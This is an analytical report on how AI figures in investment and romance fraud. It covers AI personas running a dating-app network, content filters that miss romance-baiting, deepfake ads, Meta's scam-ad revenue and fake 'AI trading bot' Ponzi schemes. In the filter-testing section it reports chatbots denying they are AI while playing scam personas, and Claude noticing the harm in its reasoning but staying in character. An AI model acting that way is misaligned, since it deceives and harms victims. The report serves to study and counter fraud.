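At least one operator has handed most of its romantic conversations to language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages.

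The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas. They handled video calls and social media follows, which helped convince users that the profiles were genuine. These workers typed little, since another model generated three replies and they tapped one. The studio paid them by the message.

There were, on average, at most 94 messages per person reached. At 0.55 cents per reply, the rate from the Haiku calculation, all of them would have cost about $13,000, or 52 cents per person. The studio's actual bill could have been quite different, because it bought access through resellers and its conversations may have been shorter or longer than assumed here.

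This shows that automated romantic chat can run at a large scale outside a laboratory. But the studio wasn't running an investment fraud. Its users bought in-app coins to keep chatting, so it made money from the conversation itself and didn't have to persuade them to send their savings to a trading platform. A compound earns nothing unless the victim invests, so it has more to lose from poor-quality chat.

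The software could also be sold as a service to smaller operators. Anthropic (2025) describes an earlier case of a romance scam bot on Telegram that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. Customers of such a service wouldn't need a compound or programmers, but they would still have to find victims and collect the money.

### Why compounds still recruit

Neal Jetton, who heads INTERPOL's cybercrime directorate, had seen no reduction in trafficking into the compounds by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026). This suggests that operators were not yet replacing workers with LLMs on a large scale. Jetton expected the number of low-level workers to decline over time, because moving people across borders and bribing officials takes so much effort, but he thought operators would still need recruiters, engineers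 and people to handle the money.

Recruitment has also widened. *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (McPherson, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds. Job adverts sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. These adverts suggest that language skills are still useful to operators despite ChatGPT. Operators may want these speakers for phone and video calls, or to catch mistakes that a worker who can't read the conversation would miss.

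AI may have affected labour in the compounds even if recruitment has held steady. When follow-up gets cheaper, more leads are worth pursuing, so an operator might keep the same workers and have each one talk to more people. Employment could even rise if the extra conversations were profitable enough. The number of workers therefore isn't enough to measure how much each one produces.

The number and location of compounds are also changing. According to McPherson, police pressure has pushed some gangs from Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa. INTERPOL (2026) says scam centres now exist worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people. A fall in staffing at Cambodian compounds could therefore mean that operators have moved their workers elsewhere.

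Relocation is one reason to expect more automation, because software is easier to move than several hundred captives. The UN drugs office expects criminals to adopt AI agents that find victims, manipulate them and launder cryptocurrency with less supervision. However, the 2026 evidence on compounds is mostly about people who use AI to do their existing jobs.

### What filters miss and how people use chatbots to check for scams

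An operator who automates conversations through a commercial model risks losing access if the provider notices. Gressel and colleagues tested whether automatic content filters would detect such conversations. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering first contact and trust-building, and human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. They also generated conversations from other types of scam.

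| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Online shopping scams flagged | Romance-baiting flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

Whenever a filter flagged a romance-baiting conversation, it did so for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive or harmful speech, but scammers try to be kind while they are building trust.

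The researchers also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 whether they were AI while the models were playing the trial's persona. None admitted it in 100 attempts per model. The dating-app network posed a similar problem because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic could not see the payments or the deception from any single exchange. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

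Companies can still catch operators by looking beyond individual messages. OpenAI began investigating the network near Poipet after a tip from WhatsApp, and the accounts contained much more than romantic chat, including forged documents and records of workers' debts. An operator who used the model only for friendly conversation would leave fewer clues. Bans raise the cost of automation because the operator has to find new accounts and may lose conversations in progress.

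People also use chatbots to protect themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to carry them out. The company had evidence of people checking for scams millions of times a month. If both estimates count uses in the same way, scammers must have used ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month.

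The ratio of scam checks to scam use doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it helps cause. The true ratio would be lower if OpenAI fails to detect some scam use. A scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, whereas a check usually protects one person, and only if that person checks before paying. Romance-baiting victims may not think to check until late, because the early messages don't mention investment and come from someone they have started to trust.

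## Deepfake celebrity adverts and the price of reaching victims

The call centres in the leak relied on affiliates, who found victims with online adverts. Many such adverts claim that a celebrity, politician or newsreader recommends the investment. Deepfakes have made these endorsements cheap to fake, but platforms still charge to show the adverts.

### From a fake endorsement to a phone call

The security company ESET calls a large family of these adverts Nomani. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, the operators of the 2024 campaign made video testimonials, some with deepfakes of celebrities. They picked names to suit each market, using Elon Musk in North America and Lufthansa or the CDU party in Germany. They ran the adverts on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube from fake or hacked accounts, including an actor's account with 300,000 followers.

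Anyone who clicked an advert reached a website that imitated a local news outlet or another organisation and asked for contact details. A caller then pressed the person to invest, take out a loan or install remote-access software. The caller may work for a call centre that bought the details from an affiliate.

The security companies Infoblox and Confiant tracked fraudulent adverts and websites for four months from October 2025. They describe a similar campaign, which they call FaiKast. Its adverts showed deepfake newsreaders speaking the viewer's language and quoting the local currency. One landing page closely copied the news site of the Canadian broadcaster CBC, with invented reader comments and pictures of the prime minister, Mark Carney. From there, viewers signed up for a fake cryptocurrency platform.

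Many of these campaigns also use cloaking, which shows the fraudulent page only to likely victims and a harmless one to everyone else, including automated scanners. A platform can therefore check an advert's link and find nothing wrong.

### What the Nomani and 15,500-site figures count

ESET's detections of Nomani rose by 335% between the first and second halves of 2024. In its report for the second half of 2025, ESET (2025) reported growth of 62% over a year, with a slight decline in the latest half. If the 62% compares two full years, these figures suggest growth had already stopped. If detections in the first half of 2024 are counted as 1, the second half is 4.35 and the year's total is 5.35. A 62% rise brings the 2025 total to about 8.7, an average of 4.3 per half, which is no higher than in late 2024.

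Detections count what ESET's software caught on its customers' devices, not the number of victims or the money scammers took. ESET also found that the adverts were running for shorter periods to avoid detection, so some of the apparent plateau could come from adverts it missed. Its report for the first half of 2026 has no chapter on Nomani.

Infoblox and Confiant found 15,500 domains using Keitaro, a commercial advertising tracker, for malicious purposes over four months. Investment scams were the largest category, but only some of them were AI-themed. Other domains hosted fake technical support or spread malware, and operators reached people through spam and hacked websites as well as adverts. The figure, which is also widely misread, is therefore not a count of AI-themed investment sites or deepfake campaigns.

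In the same research, one operator had versions of its site in languages including Polish, Swedish and Turkish. But across the AI-themed attacks that the companies analysed, the final page was mostly in Russian or English, wherever the visitor was. Many of these operators evidently made little use of translation, although cheap translation was available to all of them.

### Making an advert and showing it

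In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters rented advertising accounts from three agencies for $30 or less each, plus a commission, to show crude investment adverts. He had told the agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules. His account appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The adverts, which contained no celebrity or deepfake, showed money raining down on a man at a computer and asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week.

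Horwitz planned to spend about $300. The adverts reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and drew over 100 clicks and more than three dozen enquiries. He told everyone who enquired that it was a test. If he spent the full $300 on placements, he paid at most 1.5 cents per person reached, $3 per click and about $8 per enquiry. The call centres in the leak paid about $70 per lead. These figures are not directly comparable, because the call centres' leads had registered on a website, while some of Horwitz's had only sent a message. He had also chosen India and Brazil partly because advertising there is cheap.

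Meta's software offered to improve the adverts by generating ten variants, with AI-made people of different ethnicities and new text promising a steady weekly income. It also offered to test them all and spend more on the best performers. Horwitz declined, but a scam operator who accepted would have got both the variants and the testing from the platform.

Cheap versions are useful because nobody knows in advance which advert will work. But the operator must pay to show each one to people before judging it. Suppose an operator has $15,000 for placements, enough to reach a million people at 1.5 cents each. The share of viewers who become leads differs between versions and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%. The operator shows each version to 10,000 people, then spends the remaining money on the best one. All of these values except the 1.5 cents are invented.

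| Versions tested | Leads | Cost per lead if a version costs $200 | Cost per lead if a version costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $7.60 | $7.50 |
| 6 | 2,671 | $6.07 | $5.62 |
| 12 | 2,745 | $6.34 | $5.47 |
| 100 | 2,000 | $17.50 | $7.60 |

The operator does best with six versions when each costs $200 to produce, and with about a dozen when each costs $2. This 99% cut in production cost lowers the lowest possible cost per lead by 10%, from $6.07 to $5.47. Testing 100 versions uses up the whole budget before the operator can use the best one. The table also overstates the benefit of testing, because it assumes that the operator always identifies the best version. A typical version would produce about 20 leads from 10,000 viewers, but chance alone could easily make that 14 or 26.

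AI could save operators more when platforms remove adverts quickly. Suppose an account costs $30 and the platform closes it after the operator has spent $300 on placements. If the platform recognises copies of the old advert, the operator also needs a new one. Starting again then costs $230 (77% of the placement spending) if the new advert costs $200, but $32 (11%) if it costs $2. If accounts last until the operator has spent $3,000, those shares fall to 8% and 1%. Cheap production therefore makes fast removal much less costly for operators, which may be one reason they can afford the short-lived campaigns that ESET observed.

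### What competition does to the saving

Advertisers on Meta bid for each ad slot in a user's feed. Suppose a slot is worth 10 cents to one fraud operator, 8 cents to another and 5 cents to a shop. In a simple auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the first operator pays 8 cents and gains 2 cents.

Suppose AI makes the first operator's advert 25% more productive. The place is then worth 12.5 cents to that operator, who still pays 8 cents and keeps 4.5. But when the second operator gets the same tools, its bid rises to 10 cents, and the first operator keeps only 2.5. The platform collects 2 of the 2.5 cents that AI added to the place's value.

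How the gain is divided depends on who else is bidding. If the shop had been the only rival, the price would have been 5 cents and the operator would have kept the whole gain, at least until the shop improved its own adverts. Legitimate businesses account for most of Meta's revenue, so they probably set the price in many auctions. But they can use Meta's AI tools too, and can bid more as their adverts improve.

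Fraudsters are likely to compete hardest for the people most likely to fall for their scams. Meta chooses adverts partly based on what a user has clicked before, so someone who clicks on one scam advert tends to see more. A fraudster with a better deepfake may then have to outbid other fraudsters to reach the same person.

### Meta's internal estimates

In late 2024 Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Horwitz reported this in November 2025, citing internal documents. The projection covered illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as investment fraud. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which had clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

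Dividing the $7 billion by a year of such showings gives an average of 0.13 cents each. At that price, the $1,000 or so that the leaked call centres paid an affiliate for one depositor would buy about 780,000 showings. The average is only a rough guide, because it combines two separate estimates and covers fake shops and health products as well as investments. Horwitz's 1.5 cents was the cost per person reached, and each person may have seen the advert several times.

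Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. According to one document, a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes. For suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which made them pay more to win an ad auction.

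In the simple auction, suppose a suspect advertiser has to outbid the shop by 50%, which raises the price of a place from 5 cents to 7.5. An operator who values the place at 7 cents drops out, while one who values it at 10 cents still wins and pays the platform an extra 2.5 cents. If AI made the weaker operator's advert 25% more productive, the place would be worth 8.75 cents to that operator, who could afford to return. A penalty bid therefore works best against the least profitable frauds. Meta told Reuters that in its tests, the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

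Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company had later found a lower figure, which he wouldn't disclose. He said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Internally, Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

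Meta's handling of its Chinese advertisers shows that enforcement can have a large effect. Meta attributed 19% of its 2024 revenue from China to scams and other banned content, and a special team cut this to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. AI tools were available to advertisers throughout, so they can't easily explain both the fall and the rebound.

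### What takedown figures measure

The Australian regulator ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year, 182% more than the year before, according to Moneysmart's *An AI investment scam journey*. The page presents this as a sign that AI is "super-charging" scams, but we can't tell from the total how much of the increase came from AI, because it includes phishing sites and fake websites of all kinds and also depends on how hard the regulator looks for them.

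Meta removed more than 134 million scam adverts between January and early November 2025, but this total has the same problem, because better detection raises it even if fraud stays the same. In tests, facial recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity-impersonation adverts that Meta caught, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*.

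Searching for adverts that are still running is no more reliable. Japanese officials were using Meta's public library of adverts to check for scams. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. By the end, they had found none for four days. The deletions removed real scams, as Stone pointed out, but they also made the library look cleaner than the platform as a whole, because staff had concentrated on the terms that regulators might use. Meta later did the same in other countries.

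Belgian consumers reported losing more than €12.7 million to investment fraud and unlawful offers in the first half of 2026, two-thirds of it on fraudulent trading platforms, according to FSMA's *Investment fraud and unlawful offers* (2026). The platform figure includes losses whether or not victims found the platforms through deepfake adverts.

### Checking who the advertiser is

Taiwan has the best before-and-after evidence on making advertisers prove their identity. In 2024 its regulators ordered large platforms to verify every advertiser, and Meta staff wrote that the company could be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta estimated that before the requirement, about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan broke its rules on false advertising or banned goods. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this material as verified ones.

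In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry said that over a year, stricter rules had reduced investment scam adverts by 96% and impersonation scam adverts by 94%. The ministry's figures cover narrower categories and a longer period, and they also reflect several other measures, including its own AI system for scanning adverts and a website where the public can report them. The 29% figure is therefore the better estimate of the initial effect of verification alone.

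Even that overstates the global benefit. Many scam advertisers target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked their adverts in Taiwan, its software showed them more often elsewhere. Staff warned that the harm would move to other countries too. An operator shut out of Taiwan loses some potential victims but can spend the same money reaching others.

Verification also does little to stop an operator who uses someone else's verified account. Horwitz couldn't advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, but elsewhere he ran his adverts through accounts belonging to Meta's large Chinese agencies. In 2024 Meta found that half of the advertising from newly verified Chinese resellers, which was running at $240 million a year, broke its rules. Consultants working for Meta reported that some advertisers also used AI to make fake identity documents, so AI helps operators get adverts shown as well as make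 them.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. According to its documents, as reported in the articles on the Pulitzer Prizes site, its policy was to accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said that other tools were more effective. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the expansion would cover the highest-risk categories and leave out only low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. The plan's effect depends heavily on how accurately Meta identifies low-risk businesses, since 10% of its revenue is more than it earned from the scam adverts it rated "higher risk".

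On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam adverts. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta had not sufficiently assessed the risk from AI-made or manipulated public figures who claim to have profited from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to know who is behind each advert, for example through verification. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

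If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum would be $9.9 billion, more than the $7 billion a year the company estimated it earned from higher-risk scam adverts. Meta had internally expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

American courts have been more favourable to the company. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The investors claimed Meta's AI tools had enabled the schemes, but the judge ruled that federal securities law barred their state-law claims. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the tools helped. Other suits followed, including one in September from three users who said they lost money to cryptocurrency schemes advertised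 on Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026).

### Whether a deepfake beats an ordinary fake

Fraudsters could already put an invented quotation beside a celebrity's photograph, so the added effect of a deepfake is the difference in clicks and deposits between that advert and a fake video making the same claim. Infoblox and Confiant write that AI-personalised content, together with cloaking and selective routing of visitors, increases conversion rates, but they give no rates with or without such content. Neither ESET's detections nor Meta's revenue estimates include a comparison of the two kinds of advert.

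The history of Nomani is at most weak evidence that a lack of realism is not the main limit on these frauds. Detections more than quadrupled in 2024, when the videos were often low in quality and repeated keywords unnaturally. In 2025 ESET saw better deepfakes, but detections apparently levelled off. The better videos could still have increased the amount stolen without increasing the number of detections.

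The popularity of deepfakes doesn't prove that they work much better than other adverts. A deepfake that adds $200 to the cost of a $15,000 campaign pays for itself if it brings in 1.3% more leads of the same quality. At $2, almost any improvement is enough. Operators might therefore sensibly use deepfakes everywhere, even if the effect were too small for them to notice.

Some operators don't use celebrities. One that Infoblox tracks uses fake news articles that present AI as the trusted authority. In another case Horwitz reported, someone hacked the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and posted that she had made money from cryptocurrency. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four others were defrauded. The colleague believed he was talking to a friend, which may be more persuasive than a video of Elon Musk. Meta also now uses facial recognition, so a celebrity deepfake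 that attracts more clicks could still bring in fewer leads if Meta removes it sooner.

A proper test would show deepfake adverts and ordinary endorsements to randomly chosen groups of viewers and compare how many in each group made a deposit. Operators may already have much of the data. Keitaro is designed to measure how adverts perform, so an affiliate's tracker could hold the sign-up rate for each version, and a call centre's client records would show who paid. Investigators who seized both sets of records could compare the two kinds of advert, provided the operator had shown them to similar people.

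## Fake AI trading bots as a sales pitch

Some operators present AI as the reason to invest. They claim to have a trading bot, a program that buys and sells currencies or cryptocurrency automatically, and say it almost never loses money. They don't need AI to make this claim, and often no working bot exists. If the claim brings in more money, it does so because of what savers have heard about AI.

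### What the story does for the operator

Anyone who offers 10% a month has to explain where the money comes from. Crediting a bot instead of a brilliant human trader lets the operator avoid questions from doubtful savers about the trader's name and past employers. The operator can attribute the returns to the bot's supposed speed and refuse to give details by saying that competitors might copy it. The head of Mirror Trading International (MTI), a South African company, gave regulators this excuse for moving members' money out of their own accounts and into a single pool. He said it was the only way to stop people from stealing the company's trades. Pooling the money also meant that members could no longer watch the trading.

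The story suits people who know nothing about markets, too. MTI told them they needed no trading experience and could start with $100.

An AI sales pitch could raise two terms in the profit equation, the conversion rate q and the mean loss L, without changing the operator's costs. In the invented fraud, each paying victim is worth $7,000 after laundering. If the word "AI" raised the conversion rate from 2% to 2.2%, the operator would gain two victims and $14,000. Cutting the cost of follow-up from $100 to $86 per lead would produce the same gain.

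An absurd promise could also drive away sceptics, as Herley argued about the Nigerian emails. This helps fraudsters only if they would otherwise spend much time or money on those sceptics. MTI and YieldTrust.ai (the second case below) signed people up through websites and paid commission to recruiters, so they lost very little when a sceptic looked and left.

### Mirror Trading International

MTI was selling an AI bot more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Cornelius Steynberg founded the company in April 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order for Final Judgment by Default* (2023) in a case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. By his own account, human traders handled members' money at first and lost about 80% of it in June, so he got rid of them and "got the software working".

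From August, Steynberg claimed that an AI bot was trading currencies for the pool. He said it made 10% a month and had had only one losing day. The broker's records showed an overall loss, and Steynberg had made many of the trades himself on a phone. The statements he gave members came from a demo account, which trades with pretend money, and he had deleted the losing trades.

Members noticed that the reported trades didn't match the real ones and complained to the broker, which blocked the account in June 2020. Steynberg then said the pool had moved to another broker, Trade300, which he had apparently invented. MTI kept taking deposits until at least March 2021, although Texas had ordered it to stop in July 2020.

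At least 23,000 Americans joined, along with people in other countries. Members sent 29,421 bitcoin, but only 1,847 (6%) reached the trading account. Steynberg kept some of the rest and paid some to other members as "profits" and recruiting bonuses.

The court valued the deposits at $1.73 billion, using the price at the end of March 2021, about $59,000 per bitcoin. Many members had paid far less for their bitcoin. At $10,000 each, roughly the price in the summer of 2020, the same bitcoin would have cost $294 million. The larger figure fairly measures what members could have had if they had kept their bitcoin, but it greatly overstates how much money the sales pitch persuaded them to hand over.

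Steynberg never answered the complaint, so the evidence was never tested at trial. The judge ordered him to pay $1.73 billion in restitution and an equal civil penalty, the largest in a CFTC case, according to the law firm Willkie. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African Company to Pay Over $1.7 Billion* (2023) reports that MTI, by then in liquidation, later agreed to an order that found it liable for fraud. The broker had frozen 1,280 bitcoin, enough to cover about 4% of the restitution.

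### YieldTrust.ai

Before it collapsed, YieldTrust.ai offered a cryptocurrency program called YieldBot. According to the Texas State Securities Board's *Emergency Cease and Desist Order* (2023), the company claimed that the bot ran on "Quantum Artificial Intelligence," made 25 times the profit of any human trader, and had earned 2.6% a day for four months. It told investors to expect up to 2.2% a day or more.

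If an investor withdrew the profit each day, 2.6% would turn $1,000 into about $10,500 over a year. With the profits reinvested, the result is

$1,000 × 1.026³⁶⁵ ≈ $11.7 million

The four-month track record that YieldTrust.ai claimed would have multiplied an investment by about 22. At that rate, the owner of such a bot could have turned $10,000 into $1 billion in 15 months without asking anyone else for money.

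Investors received daily results that averaged 2.6% over one week in February 2023, but no blockchain records to check them against. They knew the chief executive only as "Benji". American regulators complained that the company had not given "any proof" that the bot existed, according to OODA Loop.

In early March an outside firm published an audit of the smart contract, the code that held investors' deposits. The audit rated the contract "DANGEROUS" because the developers could block withdrawals and take the money. It also found that payments to existing users depended on new deposits, and compared this kind of product to gambling. Some investors may have understood this and hoped to withdraw early, in which case they didn't invest because of the AI story.

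Three weeks later YieldTrust.ai announced that it was closing, citing bad publicity and Benji's food poisoning, but it continued to accept new investors. Texas, Alabama and Montana took action together in April. *Montana Commissioner of Securities Joins Other State Regulators* (2023), from the Montana Commissioner of Securities and Insurance, describes the collapsed operation as an alleged Ponzi scheme. The Texas findings give no total for deposits or victims.

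YieldTrust.ai found investors fairly cheaply. It paid online influencers and other recruiters 6% of each deposit they brought in, and covered half of that by charging investors a 3% deposit fee. The larger call-centre network exposed by a leak probably paid affiliates about 11% of its takings.

### Backward Hat Capital

In the most recent of the three cases, Backward Hat Capital, an Indiana firm, made a more modest claim, that its currency funds had never made less than 6% in a month. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Let's do 9.91'* that prosecutors charged the firm's two founders with fraud in November 2026 and the SEC sued in a parallel case. Prosecutors say the founders had raised more than $600 million from over 2,000 people since 2022. The SEC puts the total at $560 million and says they promised an "AI-driven" strategy. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

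The complaint alleges that in May an employee texted the firm's chief executive to suggest a return of 10.01% for one fund. The chief executive asked for the previous month's figure, learned that it was 9.51%, and chose 9.91%.

According to the SEC, the funds did little or no currency trading. More than $250 million went to earlier investors and more than $220 million to the founders and their companies. Investors received an "independent" audit by a business associate of the chief executive. The associate, who was not an accountant, reported that one fund held $246 million on a day when its bank account contained one dollar.

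The scheme used at least 45% of the money to pay earlier investors, while the larger call-centre network let its victims withdraw 3%. Such payments make a Ponzi scheme expensive to run, but they also help attract new investors. About $350 million of the $560 million arrived in the scheme's last year. Interest in AI may have contributed, as may three years of reported profits and the fact that earlier customers had been paid.

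| | MTI | YieldTrust.ai | Backward Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised return | 10% a month | up to 2.2% a day | at least 6% a month |
| $1,000 after a year, with profits reinvested | $3,140 | $2.8 million | $2,010 |
| How long a deposit could fund its own promised profits | 10 months | 45 days | 17 months |
| Money taken | 29,421 bitcoin | unknown | $560–600 million |
| Known investors | at least 23,000 in the US | unknown | over 2,000 |
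| Outcome | restitution and penalty orders | orders from three states | arrests and SEC suit |

The third row assumes that investors withdraw their profits and the operator keeps nothing. With no trading income, YieldTrust.ai would have needed new money within weeks, while Backward Hat could have gone more than a year without any. An AI story may make 2.2% a day easier to believe, but it doesn't help the operator pay it. When investors reinvest their profits, the operator only has to change the number on a statement. MTI automatically added members' supposed profits to their balances.

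### Regulators' warnings and the number of cases

American regulators issued two warnings about such pitches on 25 January 2024. The SEC, FINRA and NASAA, which represents state and provincial securities regulators in North America, published one jointly. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* lists typical claims, such as "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!", and advises investors to check that the seller is registered. It also warns about pump-and-dump schemes that use false claims about AI.

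The CFTC advisory *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* focused on platforms that claim AI-created algorithms can guarantee huge returns, according to Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024). It also covered cryptocurrency trading programs (Sidley, 2024). A later CFTC advisory (2025) dealt with fraudsters who use generative AI to carry out their scams.

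Checking registration would have exposed MTI and YieldTrust.ai, since neither had registered. It works less well against an operator who files false paperwork. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes SEC allegations that a fake crypto platform made bogus filings with the SEC itself and impersonated advisers at two real firms.

The joint alert says these frauds are increasing but gives no number. Four SEC cases reported between May and November 2026 add up to about $715 million, and Backward Hat accounts for 78% of that, so a yearly total could change several-fold depending on whether it included that fund.

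The AI label is also applied inconsistently. When the Texas State Securities Board (2026) acted against BG Wealth Sharing in June, it described "zero-risk" returns from algorithmic trading signals. By October, Romero's *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (2026) presented the same scheme as an AI case that had raised over $130 million by promising returns of 60% a month. Frauds with no working AI can also be counted in AI-tagged totals. For example, the OECD's *SEC Charges Texas Man for $12.3M Crypto Fraud* (2026) logs a case about fake bots as an AI incident.

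### Whether AI sells better than earlier stories

Fraudsters have long used whatever technology was in the news in their sales pitches. During the dot-com boom, WAMEX, the pump-and-dump company described earlier, claimed to be planning an electronic trading system. MTI's pitch combined AI with bitcoin, and YieldTrust.ai's combined AI, bitcoin and "quantum".

Unlike a touted share, a private bot has no public price, which is an advantage to the fraudster. WAMEX's investors could see their shares fall, but MTI's members saw only the statements Steynberg gave them. An invented human trader or currency fund offers the same advantage, so it isn't specific to AI.

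Takings don't reveal an obvious AI premium either. The averages below are the sums raised divided by the number of investors or accounts.

| Fraud | Story | Money raised | Investors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privvy Investments | AI trading bots | $12.3 million | about 150 | $82,000 |
| Fake crypto platform | AI trading signals | $12.5 million | over 300 | under $42,000 |
| 5 Fruits | automated trading bots | $4.7 million | over 140 | under $34,000 |
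| Cash FX | currency trading | over $950 million | 400,000 accounts | about $2,400 |

The Privvy figures come from the SEC (2026). Privvy's owner allegedly promised profits of more than 100% in as little as 21 days and said that federal deposit insurance protected the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026). The false insurance claim may have reassured investors more than the bots did. Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm’s Options Trading Bots Didn’t Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025) describes how 5 Fruits sold much the same product, apparently without calling it AI. 5 Fruits raised less per investor than Privvy, but the two firms may have approached people with different amounts of money.

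According to *Never a losing day* (Romero, 2026), Cash FX allegedly raised more money than Backward Hat with an ordinary story about currency trading. It promised returns of up to 15% a week and spread through multilevel marketing, in which members earn money by recruiting others. A fraud evidently doesn't need AI to become very large, although an AI story might have helped Cash FX grow faster.

A fair test of the AI trading pitch would change only the sales story. The Ontario trial discussed in the next section included such a pitch, but it mainly compared AI-enhanced scams with conventional ones.

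MTI allows a rough before-and-after comparison, since it replaced its human traders with a supposed AI bot in 2019. At least 361 members had accounts at the broker before the change, and tens of thousands of people joined afterwards. But MTI also stopped reporting real results at about the same time, so members who had seen their money disappear under the human traders now saw a profit nearly every day. False statements could have produced most of the growth even if Steynberg had credited the profits to a new human trader.

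## The Ontario trial of AI-improved scam posts

The 22% rise tried in the profit equation comes from the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (September 2024), which reports a randomised trial of conventional and AI-improved scams. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, ran the trial with the regulator. The researchers improved the scams with free or cheap AI tools that are now more than two years old, so current tools might have a larger effect.

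### Six posts and $10,000

Each of the 2,010 Canadian participants received a simulated $10,000 and saw six posts in an imitation social media feed. Three promoted legitimate investments: a cryptocurrency, an automated investment adviser and an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which trades like a share. The other three were scams offering similar products. Participants had to invest the whole sum as if it were their own money, and part of their pay depended on how their choices performed over 12 simulated months. Half the participants finished in five and a half minutes or less.

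The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw conventional scams modelled on real posts, and another saw AI-improved versions. The other two also saw the AI-improved versions, but one got a warning beforehand and the other saw labels on suspicious posts.

| Group | People | Mean placed in scams | Standard deviation | Mean portfolio after a simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
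| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 | $2,794 | $6,485 |
| AI-improved scams | 530 | $5,328 | $2,461 | $5,373 |
| AI-improved, with a warning | 511 | $4,771 | $2,765 | $6,014 |
| AI-improved, with labels | 489 | $3,682 | $3,100 | $7,266 |

The values in the last column are within a few cents of what you get by assuming that scams lost everything and legitimate investments gained 15%. With those returns, people who saw the AI-improved scams ended the year with $1,112 less, on average, than people who saw the conventional ones.

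### How precise the 22% is

The AI-improved posts took $967 more per person, a rise of 22%. Part of that gap could be luck, since one group might happen to contain more trusting people. The standard deviations, which describe how widely individual amounts varied, show how large a part luck could play:

standard error = √(2,794² ÷ 480 + 2,461² ÷ 530) ≈ $166.4

95% interval = $967 ± 1.96 × $166.4 ≈ $641 to $1,293

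That is a rise of 15% to 30% on the conventional $4,361, or 14% to 31% after allowing for uncertainty in the $4,361 itself. The effect is clearly real within the trial, but where it falls in that range would matter a lot to an operator near break-even. In the invented fraud, a 15% rise in conversion would still leave a loss of $9,000, while a 30% rise would bring a profit of $12,000.

The interval accounts only for chance in how participants were assigned to groups, not for the choice of posts. The trial used three scams of each type, and a different three might have produced a much larger or smaller gap, no matter how many people saw them.

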